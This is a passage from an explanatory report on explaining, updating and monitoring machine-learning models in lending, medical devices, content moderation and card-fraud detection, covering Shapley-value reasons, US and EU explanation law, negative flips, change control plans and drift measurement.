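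Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible sets S, so the tools use shortcuts for particular kinds of model or calculate from a sample of the sets. A small sample gives noisy values. Switching inputs separately can create impossible applicants, such as someone with no credit cards who is using 80% of their card limit. The model still scores them, and those scores affect the reasons given to real applicants. *Integrated gradients*, a related method for neural networks, adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, and that line can pass through equally unlikely combinations.

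FinRegLab and economists at Stanford tested several explanation tools by altering the inputs each tool identified and measuring how much the applicant's score changed. Many of the SHAP-based tools identified inputs that drove individual predictions, but some other tools did not. Results also depended on how the tools were implemented, so a good result for one company's use of SHAP doesn't show that another company's use is reliable.

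### Reasons taken from a constrained network

Equifax instead restricts the network so that explaining a score requires no separate tool. Monotone constraints allow each input to move the score in only one direction as it increases, so every input has a best value. The network can then calculate how many points an applicant loses by falling short of that value, much as a scorecard does.

The constraint makes the direction of each reason reliable but doesn't remove interactions. The card-use example already satisfies the constraint, since both facts only ever raise the risk. Starting with both facts at their worst, improving card use alone gains six points and improving the missed payment alone gains five. Starting with both at their best, worsening card use alone loses two points and worsening the missed payment alone loses one. A constrained model still needs a convention for dividing the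 points that depend on both facts, unless it adds up separate effects.

McBurnett and colleagues conclude that unconstrained models gave consumers nonsensical explanations in every comparison they made. But if a model counts an additional late payment in a consumer's favor, a strange explanation may be accurate. The fault then lies in the model, and giving a more sensible reason would hide that fault and make the notice worse.

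They also argue that an explanation should use no other consumer's data, which would rule out Shapley values with a reference group. US guidance is less strict, because both benchmarks it describes are averages over other applicants. They report that every unconstrained network they have compared with a constrained one became less accurate than the constrained one within a few months of deployment. A lender would want to repeat that comparison on its own loans before relying on the seller's results.

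### From numbers to a notice

A model with hundreds of inputs may have a dozen versions of the same fact. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant whose four largest Shapley values all belong to counts of late card payments, taken over 30 or 90 days and on bank or store cards. A notice that listed the top four would repeat itself and leave out the applicant's recent bankruptcy. When the lender adds up the Shapley values of related inputs, the reasons become late card payments (0.7), heavy use of available credit (0.2), large unsecured balances (0.1) and the bankruptcy (0.1). Lenders can do this because sums of Shapley values keep their meaning, unlike sums of the results from some other methods.

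Grouping gives the lender some discretion over what applicants learn. The label "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" helps a person who never had one to spot an error in the file. It may also lead someone else to keep up mortgage payments but miss payments on other debts, which would do similar damage. A very broad label such as "poor credit history" doesn't help anyone with a substantial credit history. A label can also give the wrong direction. If both very low and very high credit use raise a model's risk estimate, "credit usage too high" is false for someone who hardly borrows.

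To test the whole process, FinRegLab suggests taking a refused applicant and replacing all the inputs behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen good applicant. The score should improve, and the reason should move down the list. Testers repeat this for each reason and for many applicants. They should also test the reasons left off the notice, to see whether replacing their inputs would have improved the score more.

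A reason unrelated to the refusal would fail this test, but the test can't show which of two closely ranked reasons mattered more. In the card-use example, both reasons pass because replacing either one brings the applicant under 5%. FinRegLab acknowledges that the method provides no perfect ground truth. The method does give a lender evidence that the notices describe its own model, which a proxy can't provide.

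### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, close an account or worsen its terms. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, and its official interpretations, these must be the principal reasons and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal factor, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If the lender uses a sample form that doesn't list the actual reason, ticking the closest one is not enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

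The stated reason must be the actual cause, at least in the sense that the model used that factor and it weighed heavily in the decision. The law does not prescribe a method for measuring how much each factor contributed, and the ranking of an applicant's reasons can change depending on which permitted benchmark the lender uses. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that rely on a credit score to disclose it along with up to four key factors, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. Those factors explain the score, and a lender that discloses them must still explain its decision.

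In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, applied these rules to complex models in Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*. The circular says that a lender can't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason on the grounds that its model is too complicated to understand. A footnote adds that explanations produced after the fact are approximations, that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, and that this may be impossible for some models.

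The CFPB withdrew that circular, along with other documents, on 12 May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The withdrawal notice gives general grounds, including a policy of issuing guidance only where it reduces the burden on companies and a plan to cut the bureau's enforcement to what statute requires. It doesn't identify any error in the circular, and the bureau describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre, counted 67 withdrawn documents and published advice on how lawyers can still use them in court.

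The withdrawal did not change the duty, because the circular mostly quoted the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretations. But lenders no longer have a plain official statement that the duty covers machine learning, and the CFPB is less likely to enforce it on behalf of applicants.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three changes. The regulation no longer recognises claims that a neutral policy has a discriminatory effect, defines more narrowly what counts as discouraging applicants, and restricts lending programmes for particular groups. A second legal summary, by Financial Services Perspectives (2026), lists the same three. None of them concerns notices, so the duty to give reasons appears to be unchanged.

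The first change does alter what a notice can lead to. Congress wanted the notices partly to discourage discrimination. An accurate reason may still reveal a neutral factor that mostly hurts one group, but under the federal credit act, using that factor is now unlawful only if the lender meant it to stand in for a protected characteristic. Cooley notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still allow claims based on effects.

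Some states are adding their own duties. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires a company to describe in plain language, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the part an automated system played in the decision. People can also ask for their data, correct errors and request a meaningful human review (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). For banks, this includes showing customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection.

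The right to see their data helps applicants check the facts in a denial notice, such as whether they missed a payment. They still can't check whether the missed payment caused the denial, because that takes access to the model, which normally only the lender, its examiners or a court can get. Under the old hand-coded loan rules, an applicant who knew the policy could check both.

### Explanations under European law

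European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so giving her a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result.

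This suits models with interactions better than a ranked list of reasons. Our heavy card user could learn that either lighter use or no missed payment would have brought approval, and nobody would have to divide the seven points. The answer can also be exact, since the lender only has to run the model again with the changed values. But the answer covers only the changes the lender chose to try.

The court also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Someone outside the company can therefore check the explanation against the system behind it, although few people will take a dispute over a €10 phone contract that far.

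The Digital Services Act requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post. The statement must give the facts and circumstances behind the decision, name the law or platform rule that the post broke, explain how the post broke it, and disclose any use of automation. It must be as precise as reasonably possible and clear enough for the user to contest the decision.

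The explanation a platform gives for removing a post is closer to a legal justification than to a report on how a model works. A keyword filter could supply both, because the banned word caused the removal. A classifier trained on labelled posts gives only a score for a category such as harassment. The platform can name the harassment rule, but it has to get the explanation of why the post breaks that rule from somewhere else. A language model will readily write one, but what it writes about its own decision may not describe how it reached that decision. A persuasive explanation may therefore justify a removal that happened for another reason, such as the post containing a slur that the author quoted in order to condemn it.

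Users can check the justification by comparing the post with the rule. They can complain to the platform, which isn't allowed to decide the complaint by automation alone, and then take the dispute to an independent body. Online platforms also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can count the reasons there, but the entries don't include the removed posts, so nobody can tell from them whether a given reason was right.

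### Recommendations that a doctor can review

US medical law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device, though it doesn't entitle patients to a statement of reasons. One of the four conditions for the exemption is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains how makers can meet this condition.

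The agency recommends telling the professional what the software is for, which inputs it needs and why they are relevant. It also asks for a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including which patients the data came from. For each patient, the software should show relevant facts and gaps, such as a missing test result. The guidance is not binding, and makers may satisfy the condition in other ways.

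None of this requires the software to report which inputs caused a particular recommendation. The guidance says that seeing how the logic applied to a patient will help, but a general description of a machine-learning method can be part of an acceptable basis. The doctor can check whether the recommendation makes sense for the patient. This checks the model less well than a lender's substitution test but checks the decision better, because the doctor can examine the patient and may have information the software lacks. Even a simple list of inputs can be revealing, as with the antibiotics among the inputs to the first Epic sepsis model.

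The FDA also doesn't consider the condition met by software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review and because urgency increases *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may therefore be exempt from device regulation, while software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is not. By the same reasoning, a triage tool for an emergency department would probably still be regulated as a device, however good its explanations were.

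## Controlling changes to the model

A test result, a proof or an explanation applies to one version of a model. The lender will eventually want another version, because it has data on newer loans or because its applicants have changed. It will then need to know which decisions the new version would change.

Under the old rules, the lender could list in advance the decisions a change would affect, for instance when it raised the minimum credit score from 620 to 640. It can do the same for a few changes to a learned model. If the lender lowers its cut-off from 5% to 4%, it newly refuses only those applicants whose estimated chance of default is at least 4% and under 5%. Retraining, however, can change any applicant's estimate and therefore any decision.

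The inputs to a learned model overlap, so the weight that training gives to one input depends on which others the model has. In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the lender's model adds 0.9 to z for a missed payment, and the lender retrains it with one extra input, whether the applicant has paid a late fee. Most people who miss a payment also pay a fee, so training might split the old effect into 0.5 for the missed payment and 0.4 for the fee.

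Applicants with both a missed payment and a fee get the same estimate as before. But for an applicant whose bank waived the fee, and whose z would be −3.6 without the missed payment, the estimated chance of default falls from 6.3% to 4.3%, and the lender now approves them. For an applicant with a z of −3.2 who paid a fee but has no missed payment on record, the estimate rises from 3.9% to 5.7%, and the lender now refuses them. Nobody set out to change how the model treats missed payments. Sculley and colleagues pointed out that removing an input, changing a training setting or a shift in one input's values can have similar effects.

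### A better model with 2,000 new mistakes

Suppose a bank runs its current fraud model and a retrained one on the same 100,000 past card payments, and knows which were fraudulent. The current model misclassifies 5,000 payments and the retrained one misclassifies 4,000.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 93,000 | 2,000 | 95,000 |
| Old model wrong | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
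| Total | 96,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |

The new model fixes 3,000 of the old model's mistakes but gets 2,000 cases wrong that the old model got right. These cases are called *negative flips*, and they make up half of the new model's mistakes.

Published rates of negative flips aren't always comparable, because papers divide the number of flips by different totals. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) divides by all cases, which gives 2% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 2.1%. If the old model had been right only half the time, the second rate would be twice the first.

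The error totals alone don't show how many negative flips occurred. With totals of 5,000 and 4,000, there could be no negative flips, if the old model also made all 4,000 of the new model's mistakes, or as many as 4,000, if it made none of them. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the new model would be wrong about 4% of the 95,000 payments that the old one got right, or 3,800. Ricci and colleagues compare the actual number of flips with this figure, and the bank's 2,000 flips are 53% of it.

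Negative flips can do more harm than other mistakes because people have adapted to the old version. A doctor who has learned that a tool is reliable for certain patients will probably keep trusting it after an update that makes it less reliable for them. Other software may also depend on the old model's behaviour.

Some of the 2,000 flips may be due to chance, since retraining on the same data with a different random seed also changes decisions. The bank can measure this by retraining the old model with a new seed and counting the flips. If that alone produces 1,500, the new data may have little to do with most of the 2,000.

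The bank can also compare the two models' answers before it knows which are right. They differ on 5,000 payments, and because the decision is yes-or-no, each difference is either a fix or a negative flip. Investigators can examine a sample of those payments instead of searching all 100,000.

### Training a model to keep its successes

Developers can reduce negative flips through *distillation*, which trains the new model to imitate the old one as well as to fit the data. Distillation usually gives extra weight to examples that the old model got right, so that the new model doesn't copy the old one's mistakes. Developers can also train several new models and average their outputs, which removes some of the chance variation but requires more computation for every decision. The ELODI method avoids this extra computation by training a single model to imitate the group.

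Ricci and colleagues studied a harder kind of update, in which the new model must recognise more categories than the old one. They measured a model's *margin* on an image, the gap between its score for the right category and its highest score for any other. New categories add competing scores, so margins shrink and answers with small margins flip. During training, their method adds a bonus to the new categories' scores, which forces the model to learn stronger evidence for the old categories. It removes the bonus after training. Because this alone would leave the model weak on the new categories, the method also trains it to imitate both the old model and a new one trained in the ordinary way.

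In one experiment, the old model classified photographs into 500 categories with an error rate of 25.6%. A larger new model had to learn 1,000 categories.

| How the new model was trained | Negative flips | Errors on old categories | Errors on all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.1% | 22.3% | 26.4% |
| Imitating the old model's raw scores | 5.2% | 24.2% | 29.4% |
| Imitating a group of models (ELODI) | 4.3% | 20.4% | 24.4% |
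| Preserving margins, imitating probabilities | 3.8% | 19.2% | 25.0% |
| Preserving margins, imitating raw scores | 3.5% | 19.8% | 25.5% |

Imitating the old model's raw scores removed one percentage point of negative flips but added three points of overall error. The methods in the last three rows reduced both flips and overall error. Among those, the one with the fewest flips had an overall error rate 1.1 points higher than ELODI's, although ELODI needed eight extra models for training. When the new model was no larger than the old one, the version of the margin method that imitates raw scores cut flips from 9.2% to 6.0% but raised overall error from 32.9% to 34.1%. The version that imitates probabilities cut flips to 6.1% with no loss of overall accuracy.

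No method came close to eliminating the flips. The experiments also used photographs and doubled the number of categories, which is more like adding new kinds of prohibited content to a moderation model than refitting a credit model. A lender would therefore have to measure the methods' benefit on its own records.

Another approach keeps the old model running and chooses between the two models' answers case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists it among the standard remedies, but it works only if some signal in each case indicates which answer to trust. Sheng and Lu looked for such signals in updates to small open language models, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming problems. They tested the new model's confidence and several measures of how much the two versions' outputs differed. No signal was best for every task or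 every update.

When Sheng and Lu tested confidence on all the multiple-choice questions, it ranked a negative flip as riskier than a non-flip 59% to 63% of the time, where a coin toss would score 50%. The figure was 82% to 85% among questions that the old model had answered correctly, but someone using the models wouldn't know which questions those were.

They then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In one update this caught 40% of the negative flips, but it also lost correct answers that only the new model gave. Of the three examples they discuss, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, and it came from a programming test with no more than 17 flips. A bank has better reasons to keep the old model than to choose between the two models case by case.

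### Releasing a new version

The lender needs a release procedure that finds changed decisions before customers do. It starts with a single version number that covers everything affecting a decision: the training data, the code, the weights, the threshold and, for a language model, the prompt. Changing any one of these can change outcomes. If a retrained model's risk estimates are a fifth lower, an applicant whose estimate was 6% is now at 4.8% and gets the loan, although the 5% cut-off is the same. The version should also cover the settings used to generate the reasons for a refusal, such as the comparison group for Shapley values.

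The lender should store the model's version number with each decision. If an applicant complains six months later, the lender can then rerun the exact model that produced the refusal. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a review of principles for medical devices, notes that regulators expect version control and a record of each change.

The lender then compares the two versions case by case, on records that neither has trained on. It should set its limits before it sees the results. It might accept negative flips on up to 1% of all applications and 1.5% of those in any one group, and list some cases that must never flip. A hospital's list would include textbook emergencies.

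FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists questions for makers of medical devices, and many of the questions also suit other fields. One is how the maker will make sure that improving one measure, such as the share of sick patients caught, doesn't make another, such as the false alarm rate, unacceptably worse. Another is about reusing test data. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test, they gradually fit it to that test, so they need some fresh cases for each release.

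The lender can then run the new version in *shadow*, feeding it live applications and recording its answers without acting on them. This can expose faults that don't appear in stored records, such as a data feed that sends blanks where the training data had zeros. It also shows how many decisions would change each day. It can't show whether applicants approved only by the new version would repay.

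After that, the lender can release the new version in stages, perhaps to 1% of applicants, then 10%, then everyone. Early stages limit the damage from a fault but can miss rare faults. If 1,000 applications are processed without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 0.3%, which would mean about 300 failures in the next 100,000 applications. Until the last stage, two similar applicants may get decisions from different versions, which is another reason to record the version with each decision.

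Finally, the lender has to keep the old version and its data feeds in working order, and give someone the authority to restore it. The FDA's list includes whether the maker has criteria for doing so. Such criteria, for example a number of complaints or a rate of changed decisions, are easier to agree on before release than during an argument about whether the new model is at fault. Restoring an old version can be quick, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in 2025, but it doesn't undo the decisions already made, and although a lender can reconsider a refusal, it can't easily take back a loan.

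### Why banks retrain in batches

FinRegLab reports that banks train their underwriting models on a fixed set of records and leave each model unchanged until the developers decide to replace it. This gives staff a regular occasion to study what has changed in the data and to validate the new model before using it. A model could in principle learn from every new loan as the result came in, but continual change makes both compliance work and transparency harder. Banks seldom use such models for underwriting because they doubt that they can manage the risks.

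The release procedure compares two fixed versions case by case, so a model that updates itself every night would need a new comparison after every update. Unless the lender saved a copy each night, it also couldn't reproduce the model that refused a particular applicant or check the reasons it gave for the refusal.

Credit has the further problem that defaults are known before successes. The lender can recognise a default as soon as a borrower is 90 days behind, but has to wait two years to call a loan a success. The only results from the newest borrowers would therefore be defaults, and a model that learned from each result as it arrived would overestimate their risk. The lender can avoid this by waiting for a whole batch of loans to reach two years before updating the model with their results.

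Updating a model in batches delays its response to new conditions. FinRegLab notes that lenders can sometimes update machine-learning models faster than traditional ones after a sudden economic shock, but they still need to gather a lot of data and review the result. The argument for frequent updates is stronger in card fraud, where criminals change their methods quickly and customers soon report payments they didn't make. Even there, a bank can retrain often and still check each version before using it.

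### Medical updates agreed in advance

Change control is more formal for medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. To change the device later, the maker generally has to make another submission. This suits an X-ray machine better than a model that its maker wants to retrain every year. In 2019, the FDA proposed letting makers describe planned changes in advance, and Congress gave the idea a legal basis in 2022.

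The result is the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can later carry out the listed changes without a new application. The agency's current advice is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from August of that year. It recommends three parts:

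- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will gather data for each change, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results it must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

In a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) add that a table should link each planned change to the methods that support it. The maker can then trace each change to its tests, even though it can't trace a requirement to particular weights. The maker must follow the plan exactly, and departing from it can put the device in breach of the law.

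In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided the share of unstable patients it detects stays within a set margin of the original device's. Suppose the original detects 90% and the margin is two percentage points. A retrained model with significantly fewer false alarms falls inside the plan if the test shows it detects more than 88%. The maker then updates the labelling, tells users, files the record and releases the new version.

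In another version of the example, the maker retrains the model, discovers that it can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan covers only the detection of instability that has already started and has no method for testing a forecast, so the maker has to submit a new application even though the discovery is good news.

Comparing each update with the original device keeps small losses from adding up past the limit. If each update only had to come within two points of the previous one, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would lower detection from 90% to 82.5% without breaking the limit. But a limit on the overall detection rate doesn't control negative flips. Out of 1,000 unstable patients, a new version could detect 40 that the original missed and miss 40 that the original detected, and the rate would still be 90%.

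One such comparison tested an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs, from CT scans. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The second version identified 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%.

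The two versions gave the same answer for 96.7% of the patients, so they differed on ten. Together, these percentages imply that the new version fixed eight errors and introduced two (negative flips). That is encouraging, but a split of eight to two could easily be chance. The plan's margin was also wide. A new version would have passed if the test could rule out a drop of ten percentage points, which is a lot for a tool that finds about 41% of cases. The old version remains in use for patients without a lung-capacity measurement (29 of the 300), so the makers have a tested version to return to.

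Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of these 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A later review, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 170 devices with a plan by April 2026, a count not limited to AI devices. The 170 include 34 AI devices for radiology, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025, so use is growing from a low base.

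Dabek and colleagues call the low take-up a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unknown. Some makers may have no changes planned. Outsiders also can't easily judge the plans that exist. The radiology review found that the public summaries described no continuous monitoring of performance and gave no threshold at which drift would lead to retraining. The FDA may have seen more detail than the summaries contain.

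The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, unless the provider defined and documented the change during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

### When the vendor changes the model

All of this assumes that the organisation decides when its model changes, but a platform that rents a language model from a vendor may not. The vendor can update the model without changing its name, or retire it so that customers have to move to a successor. FinRegLab notes that a bank generally remains responsible for overseeing whether a vendor's tools comply with the rules, so the bank can't simply blame the vendor for a bad update.

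A new model that is better on average can still fail at tasks the old one could do. Sheng and Lu studied five updates within the same family of models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on one set of programming problems, every updated model failed at least 8% of the problems the old model had solved. These were small models with published weights, and larger hosted ones may do better. But the signals Sheng and Lu tested require access to a model's internal calculations, which closed commercial services don't provide.

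A customer can still check for changes by comparing the model's answers over time. It should ask for a dated version that the vendor promises not to alter, and run the same set of cases every day. If an unannounced change alters 1% of decisions, a random set of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A hosted model may give different answers to the same text even when the model hasn't changed, so the customer first has to measure how many answers change on an ordinary day. A rise above that number is a reason to investigate.

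Retirement is harder to handle because the customer can't go back to the old model. The contract should give the customer enough notice to run the old and new models side by side and adjust any prompt it wrote for the old one. An organisation that can't accept a forced change could use a model whose weights it holds, though it would then have to run the model itself and might lose some accuracy. Advance notice matters especially to a medical device maker, which could hardly follow an authorised change plan exactly if a vendor replaced the model without telling it.

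### Rewriting the prompt or relabelling precedents

Content moderation policies change often, even when the model doesn't. With policy-as-prompt, staff edit the policy text in the model's prompt and the new policy applies at once, including to kinds of post that nobody has seen before. But an edit can change any decision, including ones it wasn't meant to affect. Palla and colleagues found that altered punctuation and more concise phrasing led to different outcomes. A prompt edit therefore needs the same release procedure as a new model.

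*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative, the library of decided cases mentioned earlier. One fixed model extracts the main claim and the most suspicious passages from each post, and another converts them into a list of numbers. Each of the 16 most similar precedents then votes on the outcome, but only if the post meets that precedent's own similarity threshold. If no precedent qualifies, a person decides.

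Suppose nine precedents qualify for a post, five labelled "high risk" and four "safe". The platform then exempts a certain kind of joke from its policy, and staff relabel one of the five as safe. The vote is now five to four for "safe", and the post stays up. If the platform has recorded which precedents it counted for each past post, it can list every past decision that the relabelling would reverse. This is close to what the lender could do when it raised a cut-off from 620 to 640. After a prompt edit, the platform can only rerun the model and see what changes.

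Lu and colleagues tested the library on posts from the Chinese platform RedNotes about hostility between men and women. They ran the test before and after a policy revision, which added exemptions that changed a fifth of the labels. The table shows the share of posts each method labelled correctly, averaged over four levels of risk.

| Method | Old policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% | 46.1% |
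| Model fine-tuned on labelled posts | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Library of precedents | 83.9% | 82.8% |

The library barely lost accuracy, but it had a large advantage because expert moderators had supplied new labels for the test. It held 40,000 precedents, so about 8,000 needed new labels if the changes were spread evenly. The prompted model received only the policy text. The fine-tuned model's sharp drop suggests that it didn't learn from the new labels, and retraining it on them might have closed much of the gap. The result shows that relabelling works without retraining, but not that it takes less effort than the alternatives. The prompted model was also medium-sized and did poorly under both policies, so a stronger model might narrow the difference.

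Lu and colleagues warn that many near-identical precedents in the library can outvote better ones and multiply a single labelling mistake. The library's results can also vary between runs, depending on the model that extracts the passages. With the specially trained model, the five closest precedents never changed over five runs, but with GPT-6.1-sol, a general-purpose model, they changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of the rest.

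A platform has little choice but to write a rule and put it in the prompt when it faces a new kind of abuse with no decided cases. If it is moving the boundary of an old rule, it may already have thousands of precedents to draw on. Before any user sees the new policy, it can also test each proposed prompt edit by running the edited prompt on those precedents and reading the cases whose outcomes change.

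## Monitoring the model in use and keeping rules around it

A model can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the cases it handles change. Engineers call this *drift*. It is a particular problem in card fraud, where criminals keep looking for whatever the model lets through. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that criminals also retry old tricks occasionally to see whether the system still catches them, so a pattern that vanished last year may come back.

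*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In the table, x stands for the facts about a payment and y for whether it is fraudulent.

| Drift | What changes | Example | Visible before outcomes are known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | P(x), the mix of payments | More online shopping in December | Yes |
| Concept drift | P(y given x), the risk of a given kind of payment | Thieves switch from buying phones at night to buying groceries at noon | Not if the mix of payments stays the same |
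| Prior shift | P(y), the overall share of fraud | A data breach puts thousands of card numbers on sale | Partly |

In card fraud, the outcome is known only when a customer or the bank notices the theft. On one real system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022). Most took up to a week or ten days. Lenders wait 12 to 36 months for outcomes, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

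### What a bank can watch in the meantime

Until outcomes arrive, a bank can compare today's inputs and scores with those from a reference period. The usual measure is the *population stability index*, or PSI. The bank divides an input into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of payments in band i during the reference period and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose small, medium and large payments used to make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the total. If they now make up 40%, 30% and 30%, the PSI is 0.06. If they make up 30%, 30% and 40%, it is 0.24, above the customary alarm level of 0.2. Solozobov notes that this level has no theoretical basis.

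Small samples can cause false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew a batch of records each day for 30 days from data that never changed. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it did so on about 12 days, and with 250 on fewer than one. A bank with a million payments a day avoids this problem if it monitors them all together, but not if it monitors every small merchant separately. Another detector almost never raised a false alarm, but it also missed nearly every real change Singh introduced. The study used one dataset and altered one input, so its exact figures won't apply to other systems.

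Monitoring a model with hundreds of inputs creates more alarms than staff can follow up. FinRegLab reports that some banks therefore pay more attention to the inputs that matter most to the model, and check for unusual combinations as well as single values. Some also track the reasons applicants are refused. If "recently opened account" rises from 10% of the reasons to 30% in a week, the applicants may have changed or a data feed may have broken. A sudden jump in the number of alerts is worth investigating for the same reasons.

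None of these signs shows whether the model has become less accurate. Solozobov added artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 online payments and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators detected covariate drift (a change in the inputs) every time, but missed concept drift (a change in how the inputs relate to the outcomes) when the inputs looked the same as before. A better detector could not have caught this without the outcomes.

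Some software estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own scores. If the model gives 1,000 approved payments a 2% chance of fraud each, the software estimates that 20 of them are fraudulent. But if thieves have learned to make payments that the model scores at 2%, the estimate stays at 20 while the real number rises. Solozobov warns that this method usually overestimates accuracy just when the model is failing.

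The bank therefore has to wait for outcomes to learn how much fraud it is missing and whether its risk estimates are still right. It should compare payments of the same age, for example May's payments after 30 days with June's after 30 days. Otherwise the newest payments will seem to have the least fraud, because their victims haven't complained yet.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Waiting doesn't help with the payments that the bank blocked, because nobody sees how they would have turned out. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that accuracy measured on the known cases is merely out of date if the delay is unrelated to both the model's decision and the true answer, but is biased if the model's decision determines which outcomes anyone sees.

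Suppose the model blocks 1,000 payments in a day, of which 600 are fraudulent, and lets another 200 frauds through. Then 60% of its blocks are right, and it catches 600 of 800 frauds, or 75%. A bank that counts every blocked payment as fraud will conclude that all the blocks were right and that the model caught 1,000 of 1,200 frauds, or 83%. If the bank retrains on those records, the new model will learn from 400 legitimate payments labelled as fraud.

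The distortion can be large. In *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020), one online merchant had automatically declined about 14 times as many payments as it had confirmed as fraudulent. The researchers left the declined payments out of training to avoid this feedback loop.

The most direct remedy is to let a small random share of blocked payments through. If the bank releases 1% of its 1,000 daily blocks, after a month it will know the outcomes of 300 payments. If 180 are fraudulent, it can estimate that 60% of its blocks are right, give or take about six percentage points. At $100 each, the frauds cost $18,000. The bank can cap the loss by never releasing large payments, but then it learns nothing about how often it blocks those correctly.

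Tocker (2022), in *Virtual Control Group*, written at Meta, notes that product or regulatory constraints often rule out such experiments, and that manual review of blocked payments is slow and error-prone. Tocker instead matches each blocked payment with the ten allowed payments closest in predicted risk, and uses their fraud rate to estimate the chance that the blocked payment was fraudulent. On a public set of card payments, the estimates for groups of 100 blocked payments were off by about three percentage points on average. But a bank that blocks everything above a certain score has no allowed payments with equally high scores, so the method has to extrapolate. In simulations where the risk model had the wrong form, ranges meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only about 76% of the time.

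Investigators create a similar bias when they examine only the most suspicious cases. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends selecting insurance claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk, so that some low-risk claims are included.

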